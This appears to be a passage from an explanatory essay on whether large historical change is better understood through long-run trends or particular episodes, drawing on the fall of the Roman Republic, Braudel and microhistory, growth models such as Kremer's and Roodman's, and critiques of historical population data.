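# Long-Run Trends or Particular Episodes: How to Understand Large-Scale Historical Change

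## Trends, episodes and the question of scale

Historians studying a large change, such as the fall of a state or the start of industrial growth, have to choose how long a period and how large an area to examine. Some follow slow movements in population, prices, climate or public finance over centuries. Others study all the surviving evidence about one village, trial or political crisis. The two groups often explain the same change differently, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the past what may happen next.

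The Roman Republic, a system of elected magistrates, popular assemblies and a Senate, gave way to the rule of emperors in the late first century BC. Viewed over a hundred years or so, its end looks like the result of mounting social pressure. Conquest around the Mediterranean brought in slaves and plunder, and the rich put much of their gain into land. Rome's Italian allies supplied soldiers for the conquests but had no vote, and in 91 BC many of them went to war over it. Soldiers served overseas for years. Many owned no land and came to rely on their general, more than on the Senate, for a plot when they were discharged. On this view, some general was going to take over sooner or later, and it matters little which one did.

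Up close, the fall of the Roman Republic is a series of decisions. In 88 BC an assembly transferred command of a lucrative eastern war from the consul Sulla to his rival Marius. Sulla marched his legions on Rome, which no Roman commander had done before. The historian Appian reports that all but one of his senior officers refused to go with him. In January 49 BC Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the boundary of his province, with a single legion, because otherwise he would have had to give up his command and probably face his enemies in court. Octavian was eighteen when assassins killed Caesar, his great-uncle, and he learned that he was the heir. His stepfather advised him to decline the inheritance, but he accepted it, and by 27 BC he was ruling as Augustus.

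Both accounts can be true, because they answer different questions. The century of pressure helps explain why the Republic was fragile, while the decisions help explain why it broke when it did. They also help explain why a lasting monarchy followed, whereas Sulla, a generation earlier, had made himself dictator and then retired. The accounts also overlap. As dictator, Sulla raised the number of quaestors, the junior magistrates who entered the Senate, to twenty a year, but left the number of consuls at two. At most one in ten quaestors could now become consul. A historian who counted the frustrated candidates of the following decades would find a social pressure that Sulla had partly created.

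### The terms

A secular trend is a change in some quantity that continues for generations or centuries, such as the growth of Rome's citizen body. ("Secular" comes from the Latin for an age and has nothing to do with religion here.) An episode is a bounded course of events with named actors, places and dates, such as Caesar's march into Italy.

Macrohistory is the search for patterns across long periods or many societies. *Macrohistory* (Christian 2005) extends the term to geology and cosmology, but arguments about empires and revolutions need only the narrower sense. Microhistory is the intensive study of a small unit, such as a village, a trial or a person, to answer a large question. The large question distinguishes it from local history.

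A structural cause is a slowly changing condition, such as population, climate or public finance, that makes some outcomes more likely. Contingency is the degree to which an outcome would have differed if something small or accidental had been different. *Explaining large historical change* describes a contingent event as one where several separate strands of influence happen to meet, each of which "could have been otherwise". Every strand may have ordinary causes, so "contingent" does not mean "uncaused". Contingency is closely related to path dependence, in which early accidents in a process continue to affect its later course. For example, Sulla's march on Rome showed every later general that it could be done.

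### Scale and law are separate questions

People often confuse the argument about scale with the argument about whether history has laws. The vocabulary for the second argument comes from the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband, who set it out on 1 May 1894 in his inaugural address as rector of the University of Strasbourg, *Geschichte und Naturwissenschaft* ("History and Natural Science"). His contemporary Wilhelm Dilthey had founded the human sciences on a special kind of inner experience. Windelband rejected this basis and divided the sciences by what the investigator is trying to find out. He called an inquiry nomothetic if its aim is to find general laws, with each case treated as a specimen, and idiographic if its aim is to describe one thing in its individuality.

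The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband* explains that an investigator can approach the same object with either a nomothetic or an idiographic aim, so the distinction does not divide the world into two kinds of object. It also explains that idiographic work depends on general causal knowledge from nomothetic work. For example, a historian who thinks Caesar crossed the Rubicon because he feared prosecution is already assuming something about how ambitious men respond to threats.

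Whether a study is nomothetic, meaning that it seeks general laws, or describes particular events does not depend on its scale. A history of the world's diseases may cover thousands of years and still only describe a sequence of events that happened once. An economist may use the land sales of a single village to test a general claim about markets. Structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin developed, is both large in scale and nomothetic. According to the theory, population pressure, competition among elites and weak state finances together produce waves of political violence. A 1959 book by the American scholar George R. Stewart is small in scale and about a particular event. It spends over three hundred pages on a failed assault of about twenty minutes at the Battle of Gettysburg.

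Merging the two distinctions leads to bad inferences. Someone who finds no law of revolutions may conclude that long trends explain nothing, even though a rise in population could have strained one kingdom's finances without there being any rule that such strain brings civil war. Others may treat a trend as a law and project it forward. Windelband contributed to the confusion because he tended to use "nomothetic" as a synonym for "natural" and "idiographic" as a synonym for "historical", which undermined his own point.

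### Three timescales, and a reaction

The best-known case for the long scale came from Fernand Braudel, a leader of the French *Annales* school, which had turned from politics and diplomacy towards economies and societies. In *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1949), he divided historical time into three. Geographical time is the almost motionless history of people and their environment. Social time is the slow movement of economies, states and civilisations. Individual time is the time of events, which he compared to foam on the tide and told readers to distrust. His essay *History and the Social Sciences* (1958) gave the scheme its usual labels of event, conjuncture and *longue durée*. A conjuncture is a movement of ten to fifty years, such as the rise in European prices from 1791 to 1817, while the *longue durée* is measured in centuries. His example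 of the *longue durée* was the European economy from the fourteenth century to about 1750, with its fragile populations, dependence on ships and dominant merchants. This was a huge subject, but it had a beginning and an end. Lee (2018), in *Lessons of the Longue Durée*, argues that Braudel avoided timeless generalisation by working within such limits, which makes him a historian of subjects that are both large and particular.

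Microhistory began in Italy in the 1970s as a reaction against the Braudelian programme of long-run history. Its main figures were Carlo Ginzburg, Giovanni Levi, Edoardo Grendi and Carlo Poni. In *Microhistory* (1993), Ginzburg recalls his quarrel with "serial history", the branch of that programme that studied only what repeats and can therefore be put into a series. The French historian François Furet had held that the lower classes of preindustrial Europe could be studied only through statistics. Ginzburg answered with *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976), a book about the ideas of a single sixteenth-century miller whom the Inquisition condemned to death. According to Trivellato (2011), in *Is There a Future for Italian Microhistory*, the group used the small scale to test large explanations as well as to recover forgotten people. Levi followed an exorcist in seventeenth-century Piedmont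 and found that land prices there depended on kinship, credit and charity as well as on supply and demand. Ginzburg has since complained that people wrongly take "micro" to describe the size or importance of the subject.

Historians also argue about temperament. In 1975 the American historian J. H. Hexter attacked Christopher Hill, a Marxist historian of seventeenth-century England, as a "lumper", someone who presses scattered evidence into one big picture. "Splitters" pull such pictures apart. Corfield (2019), in *Are You a Lumper or Splitter?*, traces the two terms to a letter Charles Darwin wrote in 1857. Hexter's more serious charge was that Hill selected the quotations that suited him. Hill denied this but readily admitted that he looked for meaning in history. Hexter also lumped when he wrote about history as the growth of freedom. Temperament is separate from scale, since a historian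 can lump together the households of one village as readily as the empires of Eurasia.

### Four things "understanding" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History* recommends a middle scale, "meso-history", which covers a region or a nation, on the grounds that a village may be too particular to interest anyone and a world history too general to check. This is a sensible default, but whether a region is the right unit depends on what the inquirer wants to do. "Understanding" a large change covers at least four tasks.

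Describing a change means establishing what happened, when, and how much. Describing a trend requires counts that officials made in roughly the same way for a long time, or else a proxy, which is a measurable trace, such as lead in ice, that researchers use to estimate something nobody recorded. Describing an episode requires letters, minutes, court records and a reliable order of events. These kinds of evidence are not interchangeable, since historians cannot calculate the population of Italy from Cicero's letters or learn from population figures who said what in the Senate. The choice of words can also be contentious. Historians of Detroit in 1967, for example, have to decide whether they are writing about a riot or an uprising.

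Explaining a change requires a mechanism, the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. Some explanations identify the conditions that made an outcome likely. Others show how an outcome that looked unlikely was possible, as with Prussia's defeat of a superior French army in 1870. Long trends should help more with the first kind and close study with the second. The two approaches also complement each other, because a correlation across centuries does not show how one thing led to the other, and a mechanism that a historian has traced in one village may not have operated in the next.

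A forecaster can estimate the odds that a state will fall into civil war without knowing why any past civil war happened. The forecaster can start with a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared, and take the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within that class. Deep knowledge of Rome is little help in calculating a base rate, because Rome is only one case, but it may help a good deal in judging whether Rome belongs in the class.

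Deciding what to do rests on a forward-looking counterfactual, a comparison of what will happen if we act with what will happen if we don't. A structural cause can be real and still be of no use to the person who has to act. A senator in 50 BC could not undo a century of conquest, but he could vote. In December of that year, by Appian's figures, the Senate voted 370 to 22 that Caesar and his rival Pompey should both lay down their commands. A consul hostile to Caesar dismissed the meeting and went to Pompey for an army instead. That week, the majority needed to understand the consul rather than the long-term effects of conquest. Structural causes become more useful to understand when there is more time to act on them. In AD 6 Augustus set up a treasury to pay soldiers at discharge, which weakened their dependence on individual generals. That dependence was one of the slow pressures that had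 helped to bring down the Republic, and Augustus had the years and the power to reduce it.

So whether to rely on trends or episodes may depend on the task, even for one state in one year. It would be reasonable to trust a long series for the forecast and a close study of the people involved for the decision.

### Four cases

Four changes make good tests, because historians have studied each of them both as a slow process and as a run of events.

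- The crisis of the Roman Republic, 133–27 BC. It runs from the killing of Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune who had carried a law to redistribute public land, to the Senate's grant of the name Augustus to Octavian.
- The sixth-century plague, from AD 541. It appeared in Egypt in that year and in Constantinople, the capital of the eastern Roman Empire, in 542. It came back in waves for about two hundred years. Historians disagree sharply about how many people it killed.
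- The English Civil War, from 1642. Charles I raised his standard against Parliament at Nottingham in August of that year. His opponents executed him in January 1649, and the fighting ended in 1651.
- British industrialisation, conventionally about 1760 to 1840, the period in which cotton mills, coal and steam power transformed the economy. It has no first day, and the conventional dates depend on which quantity one watches. Some historians start the story in the seventeenth century, when workers were already moving out of farming.

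## The case for starting from long-run trends

British industrialisation gives the long view its best argument, which usually runs like this:

1. Some historical changes are far larger than others.
2. Their size shows only against a long baseline.
3. People remember episodes for their drama, which has little to do with size.
4. So anyone who learns history as a run of episodes will misjudge what mattered.

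The first two claims hold up fairly well, and the claim about drama is perhaps half right. The conclusion is the weakest because it depends on what "mattered" means, and we can't settle that with a chart.

### How large was the largest change?

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser (2017) tried to compare the sizes of historical changes directly. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know which future developments might transform the world as much as industry did. For each of several aspects of human well-being, he looked for a measure that reached back to about 1000 BC. He then compared how much the measures changed before 1760 with how much they changed after 1800.

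World life expectancy at birth probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its earlier peak. The economist J. Bradford DeLong estimates that output per person stayed between $90 and $200 a year (at 1990 prices) from ancient times to 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. The other four measures were the share of people in extreme poverty, the share living in a democracy, the energy each person captures as food, fuel and raw materials, and war-making capacity.

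Muehlhauser's study of well-being used war-making capacity as a stand-in for technology in general. He reasoned that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and that historians have always been obsessed with recording wars. The scores came from the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris, who gave the West 250 points for the year 2000 and every society before 1600 less than 0.2.

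All six measures bend sharply in the nineteenth century, and Muehlhauser concluded that no other transition in recorded history was close to it in size. He looked for an equally large change in the opposite direction and did not find one. By his estimates, the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's people between 1345 and 1353, and Genghis Khan's conquests killed 9.5%. The First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed 4.1%. None of these catastrophes seems to have had a lasting effect on the trend in any of the six measures.

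Part of the flatness before 1800 comes from how he drew the lines. He had no continuous series for early life expectancy, so he drew a slowly rising line to represent what historians roughly believe, and he did the same for poverty. His source on democracy starts in 1800, so he entered zero for every earlier year. The energy and war scores cover only the leading regions of East and West. The six measures also aren't independent. A society that learns to burn coal efficiently will probably get richer, arm itself better and keep more of its children alive, so finding the same bend in all six is weaker evidence than it looks.

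Muehlhauser also says he found no usable long-run figures for happiness or for trust and community, and that he tried to estimate the share of people enslaved over time but gave up. He guesses that the trend in slavery might not have followed the others until about 1900. He also assumed that industrialisation caused the nineteenth-century bends in the trends, a view he calls "quite plausibly wrong" and hard to prove.

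These caveats don't overturn the claim about size, at least for material conditions. In DeLong's figures, income per person varied by a factor of a little over two before 1800 and then rose about 33-fold. If the true pre-industrial peak had been three times his estimate, the later rise would still have been elevenfold. Every regional life expectancy Muehlhauser found for the ancient and medieval world was below 45 years. It is much less clear whether people also became happier on anything like this scale, because people adapt to their circumstances and there are no medieval surveys of how people felt about theirs.

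### Why nobody noticed slow growth

The claim about baselines rests on simple arithmetic. Growth of 0.1% a year multiplies output by about 2.7 in a thousand years, while growth of 2% a year multiplies it by about 7.2 in only a hundred.

Over sixty years in the slow economy, output would rise by 6%, less than the difference between a good harvest and a bad one, and the economy would seem to stand still to someone living through it. At 2%, output more than triples in the same period, and everybody notices. A cotton spinner in Manchester in 1840 could see that the world was changing, but would have needed a thousand-year series to see how unusual the change was.

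People who plan for the future still make this mistake. In *The History Manifesto*, which urges historians to return to studying long periods, Guldi and Armitage (2014) describe a commission that Oxford's Martin School set up to study the long-term future. The commission, which included no historians, looked for "megatrends" in such areas as population, inequality and migration, but its 2013 report took most of its evidence from the previous thirty years. Anyone whose figures begin around 1950 is likely to think economies normally grow by a steady 2 or 3% a year, though such growth would have been extraordinary for most of recorded history.

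A long baseline can hide things too. In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Morris described plotting his scores for Eastern and Western societies over thousands of years. On an ordinary scale, the scores look like zero until about 1800 and then rise almost vertically. A logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the score by ten, shows that they had been growing very slowly for millennia. The ordinary scale also hides the swings in income before 1800, some of which must have meant a good deal of hunger.

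The modern rise in incomes is exceptional on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, and neither scale is the correct one. On the logarithmic scale, DeLong's income estimates vary by about one doubling before 1800 and rise by about five doublings afterward.

### What people remember, and what historians study

Reading about famous episodes is an unreliable way to learn which changes were large, because people don't remember events in proportion to their size. Death tolls are a rough measure of size. Muehlhauser estimates that the An Lushan rebellion, which broke out in Tang China in 755, killed about 5.6% of the world's population, and that the First World War killed about 0.8%. Estimates for the eighth century are very uncertain. Still, most European and American readers know a great deal about the First World War and have never heard of the An Lushan rebellion.

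The rebellion is obscure in London because it happened far away and long ago, and was recorded in a language that few people there read. It was certainly dramatic. A trusted general turned on his emperor, the court fled the capital, and mutinous guards forced the emperor to have his favourite consort killed. Chinese poets wrote about it for centuries. Memory seems to depend on nearness and surviving documents at least as much as on drama, and either way an event's fame is a poor guide to its size.

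This point concerns popular memory, and professional historians choose their subjects differently. But Guldi and Armitage accuse the profession of a similar narrowing. They argue that between about 1975 and 2005 most historians retreated to studying periods of five to fifty years, and so lost the public and policymakers to economists and pundits. Their main statistical evidence was the number of years covered by American doctoral dissertations, which they estimate averaged about 75 in 1900 and about 30 in 1975, and recovered only in the twenty-first century.

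Cohen and Mandler (2015), in the exchange *On The History Manifesto*, rechecked the chart and found something close to the opposite. Dissertations from 1900 covered about 50 years on average. The periods covered grew longer from the mid-1960s until 2000, then stayed about the same length. Cohen and Mandler also sampled nearly 1,100 books that the *American Historical Review* had reviewed in eight of the years between 1926 and 2006. The median period covered more than doubled between 1966 and 1986, when historians were supposedly abandoning the long term. The share of books covering five to fifty years fell over the eighty years.

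Guldi and Armitage misread the long series at the centre of their argument, which is awkward in a book that praises such series. They replied that their critics were defending business as usual and ignoring a crisis in the humanities. That may be true, but it does not correct their reading of the chart. The journal's editor, introducing the exchange, pointed out a weakness in using titles to count the years a study covers. Braudel's book on the Mediterranean is the most famous long-run history, but judged by its title it covers only the 71 years of Philip II's life.

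Cohen and Mandler also reject the assumption that a study matters more if it covers more years. *The History Manifesto* partly agrees. Its second chapter, on the "Short Past", credits narrow studies with showing the public that people constructed racism and nationalism, which many had thought natural. It also praises Geoff Eley's 1984 work, which challenged the belief that Germany had been bound to follow its own peculiar path. No one could have drawn these large conclusions from a chart of life expectancy.

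### The measure decides the ranking

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, tried to fit all of human history into a single table. He included an event if it changed what the average person was able to do, or how healthy, safe and fulfilled they were. One column covers all of prehistory, three cover roughly the first six thousand years of civilisation, two cover the next three hundred years, and six cover the last two hundred. The table leaves out Charlemagne, and the fall of the Roman Empire does not clearly count as a watershed. Karnofsky thinks the development of lenses, which led to spectacles, microscopes and telescopes, was far more important, and he is not sure he would mention the Roman Empire at all if he taught a history class.

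This is defensible by his chosen measure, but another measure would change the ranking. Hundreds of millions of people speak languages descended from Latin, so anyone who ranks events by their effect on how people talk, worship or draft contracts will put Rome near the top. Someone who includes animal welfare will get a different list again. Karnofsky names factory farming as the clearest case in which industrialisation made the world worse, and none of Muehlhauser's six measures captures it. Choosing a measure is unavoidable, and Karnofsky is open about his choice, but a chart that ranks events by that measure can't show whether the measure was a good one.

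One reader raised a different objection to the table, that Rome may have mattered because of what it made possible, even if it did little for the average Roman. For example, Rome spread Christianity across Europe, and Christian ideas later contributed to the campaign against slavery. Karnofsky replied that tracing causes would have made the table unmanageable. He added that he is sceptical by default when someone credits a recent change to an idea that had been around for centuries while little happened.

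That rule of thumb is sensible, but it fits modern science poorly. The historian Ada Palmer argues that Francis Bacon "invented progress" in the early seventeenth century, by which she means a deliberate, collective effort to make each generation's life a little better. By her account, the programme took about two hundred years to produce much of practical use, apart from a few things like better navigational instruments and the lightning rod. Muehlhauser's lines are nearly flat for most of that time. Measures of outcomes like his can show when the benefits arrived, but not when their causes began.

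Muehlhauser considers a related possibility, that some disaster might have prevented an earlier take-off. He calls this an "invisible" trajectory change, because the trend lines would be flat when the most important event occurred. He doubts that this happened, since industrialisation needed several conditions at once and the others were probably not in place. His argument covers disasters that blocked a take-off, but not small early steps that made the later one possible, which someone studying particular episodes would hope to find.

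Looking for early steps also risks producing "Whig history", which presents the past as inevitable progress towards modern liberal institutions. Palmer (2016), in *On Progress and Historical Change*, warns that historians who write this way give too much attention to whoever took a step "forward" and dismiss everyone else as a dead end. Her example is Marsilio Ficino, a Renaissance philosopher who wanted to use Platonic reason to heal the soul. Historians who treat the Renaissance as a battle of reason against faith have to make him a hero or a villain, or leave him out.

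A table that gives half its columns to the last two hundred years is open to this criticism, but it would be unfair to say that measurement alone creates the problem.

Life expectancy in 1500 was low whatever anyone thinks of liberal democracy, and Palmer herself says that it is hard to call the eradication of smallpox anything but progress. Bias enters through the choice of what to count and how to present it. Palmer shows two maps drawn from the same world population figures. One draws the dense areas as green and brown mountain ranges, like a landscape. The other turns them upside down and colors them yellow on a black background, so that they look like pus dripping from an infection.

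### The view from 30,000 feet

Morris has spent his career studying long-run trends and is fairly frank about the limits of this approach. In a January 2015 column for the forecasting firm Stratfor, he compares it to looking down from 30,000 feet. He acknowledges that no one could have predicted from archaeology that Islamist gunmen were about to murder 17 people in France that month, but adds that it would also be hard to tell from the gunmen's biographies where the violence was leading.

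To answer that question, Morris recommends what he calls relational analogies. Analysts who use a formal analogy match one case with another, such as China's rise today with Germany's a century ago, and expect the same outcome. Such analogies are easy to cherry-pick, and some analysts seem to compare every crisis to Chamberlain's dealings with Hitler. Analysts who use a relational analogy first find a pattern across many cases and then ask where the new case fits. Morris's example is that Russian governments have cared intensely about warm-water ports since the sixteenth century. Someone who knew this might have expected Russia to take great risks over Crimea in 2014.

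This is better than arguing from one case, but it is still open to cherry-picking. Morris wrote about Crimea after the event. The pattern he describes in the column, that societies in decline turn inward and towards religious violence until they prosper again, rests mainly on Rome and China. He allows that recovery could take anything from a few generations to a thousand years, so it is hard to see what would count against the forecast. But he claims only that long-run history narrows the range of possible futures, which seems about right.

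In the 80,000 Hours interview, Morris tells a story about a turkey to explain why forecasters should begin with long trends. A farmer feeds the turkey every morning for most of a year, so it concludes that mornings are safe, but then the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. The story arguably supports the other side, because the turkey had data from its whole life and was still wrong, since it did not know why the farmer was feeding it. Morris accepts that forecasters must also understand what drives trends and what disrupts them. That requires knowing the mechanism, which a longer data series won't provide.

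### One curve for all of history

The most ambitious use of the long view is to describe the whole human past with a single growth curve, and some economists have proposed a mechanism that would produce one. Michael Kremer's 1993 version rests on two ideas. The first is that for most of history, better technology fed more people without making them much richer, so population rose in step with technology. The second is that more people have more ideas, which anyone can copy, so technology improves faster when the population is larger.

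Suppose, in the simplest form, that population *P* is proportional to the level of technology, and that technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to *P*. Then population also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own size, which we can write as *aP*, where *a* is a constant. The number of people added each year is that rate multiplied by the population:

dP/dt = aP²

In ordinary exponential growth the percentage rate is fixed, so every doubling takes equally long. Here, the rate doubles whenever the population does. Solving the equation gives

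P(t) = 1 / (a(T − t))

where *T* is a fixed date that depends on *a* and on the starting population. Going from *P* to 2*P* takes 1/(2*aP*) years, and going from 2*P* to 4*P* takes 1/(4*aP*), half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, then 250, then 125. These add up to 2,000 years, however many doublings there are. So the curve becomes infinite at a finite date, *T*. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

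In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this family to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They evidently meant the day as a joke, but the curve stopped matching the data long before then. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Population more than doubled in those years, so according to the equation the growth rate should have more than doubled too. Better technology was no longer producing more people, because richer families were having fewer children.

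David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, kept the idea but applied it to the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a more general equation, in which *y* is world output and *s* is a constant:

dy/dt = sy^(1+B)

If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, the equation has the same form as Kremer's simple equation. For any *B* above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Using estimates of output since 10,000 BC, Roodman puts *B* at 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

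Smooth equations can't represent plagues or lucky inventions, so Roodman adds a random shock at every instant, using mathematics that economists developed to price stock options. The model then produces many alternative histories from the same start. In one, growth explodes by 3000 BC, as if someone had invented the wheel a thousand years early. In others, it has not exploded by AD 5000. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable, but an explosion is still almost certain when the model starts from actual output in 2019. The median date is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

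World output cannot become infinite, and Roodman does not think it will. New inventions take time to spread, and that delay is enough to prevent it. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to his model, the explosion in output turned into a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could go sharply up or down.

Roodman's theoretical point is harder to dismiss than the date. Standard growth models settle into steady growth because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the economy does. Roodman shows that without this assumption, growth speeds up by itself once societies spend part of their output on better technology, as they plainly do. An economy might start with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produce one unit of output. In the first generation, reinvestment doubles each of these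 inputs. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used twice as productively, yield four times the output. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input triples and output grows ninefold.

The model fits the industrial period poorly, however. When Roodman fitted it only to the data before 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the intervening data. The figures since 1990 are all on the low side. If the model were right, the highs and lows should be scattered at random. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that his model is not flexible enough to capture it.

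### Continuation or break?

Benjamin Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the single curve has very little support. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. Most of the early figures are too unreliable to show any pattern, and the better archaeological series are, if anything, weakly against the curve. He also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data, and that it probably exaggerates how far innovation drove growth before modern times.

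Roodman and Garfinkel mostly tested accelerating growth against different alternatives. As Garfinkel notes, Roodman mainly compares it with growth at one constant rate throughout history, which fits much worse. Garfinkel compares gradual acceleration with a sudden step up. Accelerating growth can fit the data far better than constant growth and still fit no better than a sudden step.

A long reply posted under Garfinkel's summary defends the curve. It argues that if the early data are worthless, they can't count against continuous acceleration either, so readers should go back to whichever hypothesis was more plausible to begin with. A model with three separate growth rates, for foragers, farmers and industry, has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it should fit the data better and deserves less credit when it does. And since 1500, when the data are more reliable, growth has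 clearly accelerated over centuries rather than in one jump.

The argument about adjustable numbers is a good one, but the evidence since 1500 is less decisive than it looks, because a break can also produce gradual acceleration. As the same reply mentions, this can happen when a fast-growing region becomes a larger share of the world economy. Suppose a small region grows at 2% a year while the rest of the world grows at 0.1%. World growth is about 0.12% when the region produces 1% of world output and about 1.05% when it produces half. That shift takes about 245 years, though neither the region nor the rest of the world changes its growth rate. Those years look like a sharp corner on a chart that starts in 10,000 BC, but like a smooth acceleration on one that starts in 1500.

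Work on Britain suggests that industrialization started slowly there. Kedrosky, in *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, describes how a "gradualist" view won over economic historians, who now accept that the famous inventions emerged slowly in a few tiny sectors. Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, reports that a growing number of scholars doubt whether the term "Industrial Revolution" is useful. Crawford (2022) keeps the term but treats steam and coal as part of broader and longer trends. A slow start in Britain is compatible with both Roodman's and Garfinkel's readings of world history.

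Forecasts depend heavily on whether a single curve describes history or industrialisation was a one-off break. If a single curve describes history, acceleration is normal and the fairly steady growth of rich countries over the last two centuries is the exception. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports that the model gives a 50% chance of world output growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. At that rate, output doubles in under three years, compared with 23 years or more at the growth of about 3% or less that standard forecasts assume. If industrialisation was a one-off break, past growth alone gives no reason to expect such acceleration, and anyone predicting another break has to explain what will cause it.

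Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause, and it would fit Kremer's mechanism well. The old feedback weakened when extra output stopped leading to extra people, but if machines can do research, extra output can again lead to more researchers. Someone who believes in a one-off break can accept all of this. The argument would then rest on what the machines can do, and the shape of growth since the Stone Age would add little to it.

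Someone who sees history as a series of breaks can still expect fast growth. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of separate exponential phases, each faster than the last. According to Roodman's account, he projected a next phase in which output would double in a matter of days. He was extrapolating from only a handful of transitions, which is a weak basis for a forecast. Even so, a forecaster who rejects the single curve still has to decide whether industrialisation was the last such transition.

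Roodman's paper reappeared as a preprint in May 2026 with its text still dated June 2020, so its estimates use no data from after 2019. Adding more years of world output would help only slowly, because a new, fast-growing sector barely affects the total while it is small. In an example from the reply to Garfinkel, an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two would add about five percentage points to world growth by the time it made up a tenth of output. A forecaster who measured that sector directly would see the change coming several years earlier, without needing data on ancient populations.

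## How long data series mislead

Curves like Kremer's and Roodman's begin in centuries when almost nobody was counting people. Many of the early population figures that economists use come, directly or at second hand, from the *Atlas of World Population History*, a paperback that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. It gives populations for countries and regions at intervals of a century or half-century, in some cases back to 400 BC. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often," openly acknowledging that some of the figures were guesses.

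### Guesses that became data

*We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) traces the population figures in McEvedy and Jones's book to their sources. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they used these to estimate the population as far back as 400 BC. They thought Afghanistan resembled Iran, so they gave it half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. For medieval Poland they relied on "likely" densities, based roughly on how many people they supposed that kind of economy could feed.

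The Polish method can lead studies of economic growth into circular reasoning. An economist who wants to know whether the medieval Polish economy grew has no output figures, and may use population instead, reasonably assuming that more food meant more people. But McEvedy and Jones based their population figure on their opinion of the economy, so it isn't independent evidence of growth. Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known estimates of world income, preferred McEvedy and Jones's African figures to older ones because the two had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". He offered no separate evidence that African economies had been dynamic.

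The world totals have a similar problem. McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for AD 1 partly on the grounds that it better fit the exponential curve they believed everyone accepted. Anyone who tests Kremer's growth model on such figures is partly testing it against a curve the compilers had in mind. McEvedy and Jones also had the population double between AD 1 and 1000 in 35% of the countries they covered, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Agreement with other databases adds little support, since Maddison kept about three-quarters of their figures for the year 1000 unchanged.

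Economists often defend rough data with a textbook result about classical errors, which are random and unrelated to a variable's true value. Classical errors in the outcome a study is trying to explain make the estimate less precise but don't bias it in either direction. McEvedy and Jones's errors are not classical, because they rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones, so the size of the error depends on the size of the population. They rounded populations below a million to the nearest 100,000, those from 1 to 10 million to the nearest 250,000, and those from 20 to 100 million to the nearest million.

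Rounding alone can make growth estimates very uncertain. The atlas gives Portugal 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%. Before rounding, the first figure could have been anything from 850,000 to 950,000 and the second anything from 1.125 to 1.375 million, so growth over the century could have been anywhere from 18% to 62%. (Guinnane gives 19% and 58% because he divides both changes by the reported 900,000.) This range assumes that the unrounded guesses were right, but they probably contain much larger errors. Where the compilers reasoned from the state of the economy, those errors also aren't classical.

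Some economists then split the atlas's regions into countries, which made the data look richer than it was. The atlas divides Africa into only 12 regions, but Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian's study of whether the potato raised populations in the Old World included 47 African countries. Every country in a region gets the same growth rate, so splitting the region adds observations but no new information about growth. When Guinnane removed the African countries that came from splitting regions, the estimated effect of the potato fell only slightly, from 0.033 to 0.030, but he could no longer distinguish it from zero. When he removed such countries on every continent, the estimate rose to 0.058 and was clearly positive again. The potato may still have raised populations, but the estimate's sensitivity to which countries are included is a reason to doubt how solid the result is.

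Demographers can do much better where they have records of births and deaths. E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield worked backwards from the 1841 census of England and Wales, using estimates of births, deaths and migration to calculate the population for each year back to 1541. The atlas shows England gaining 750,000 people between 1600 and 1650 and another 750,000 by 1700. Wrigley and Schofield found that the population grew faster than that in the first half of the century, by 0.5% a year, and then declined slightly. A historian of the English Civil War who relied on the atlas would see steady growth throughout the century and miss when population pressure stopped rising.

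### Whom did the Romans count?

Rome looks like a better case because its officials counted people. *Roman Census Figures* (Adams 2010) tabulates many of the totals that ancient writers preserved. The number of citizens is given as 394,736 in 125/4 BC, 394,336 in 115/4 BC, 463,000 in 86/5 BC and about 900,000 in 70/69 BC. In 28 BC, under the future Augustus, it is 4,063,000, about ten times the figure for 115/4 BC, less than ninety years earlier.

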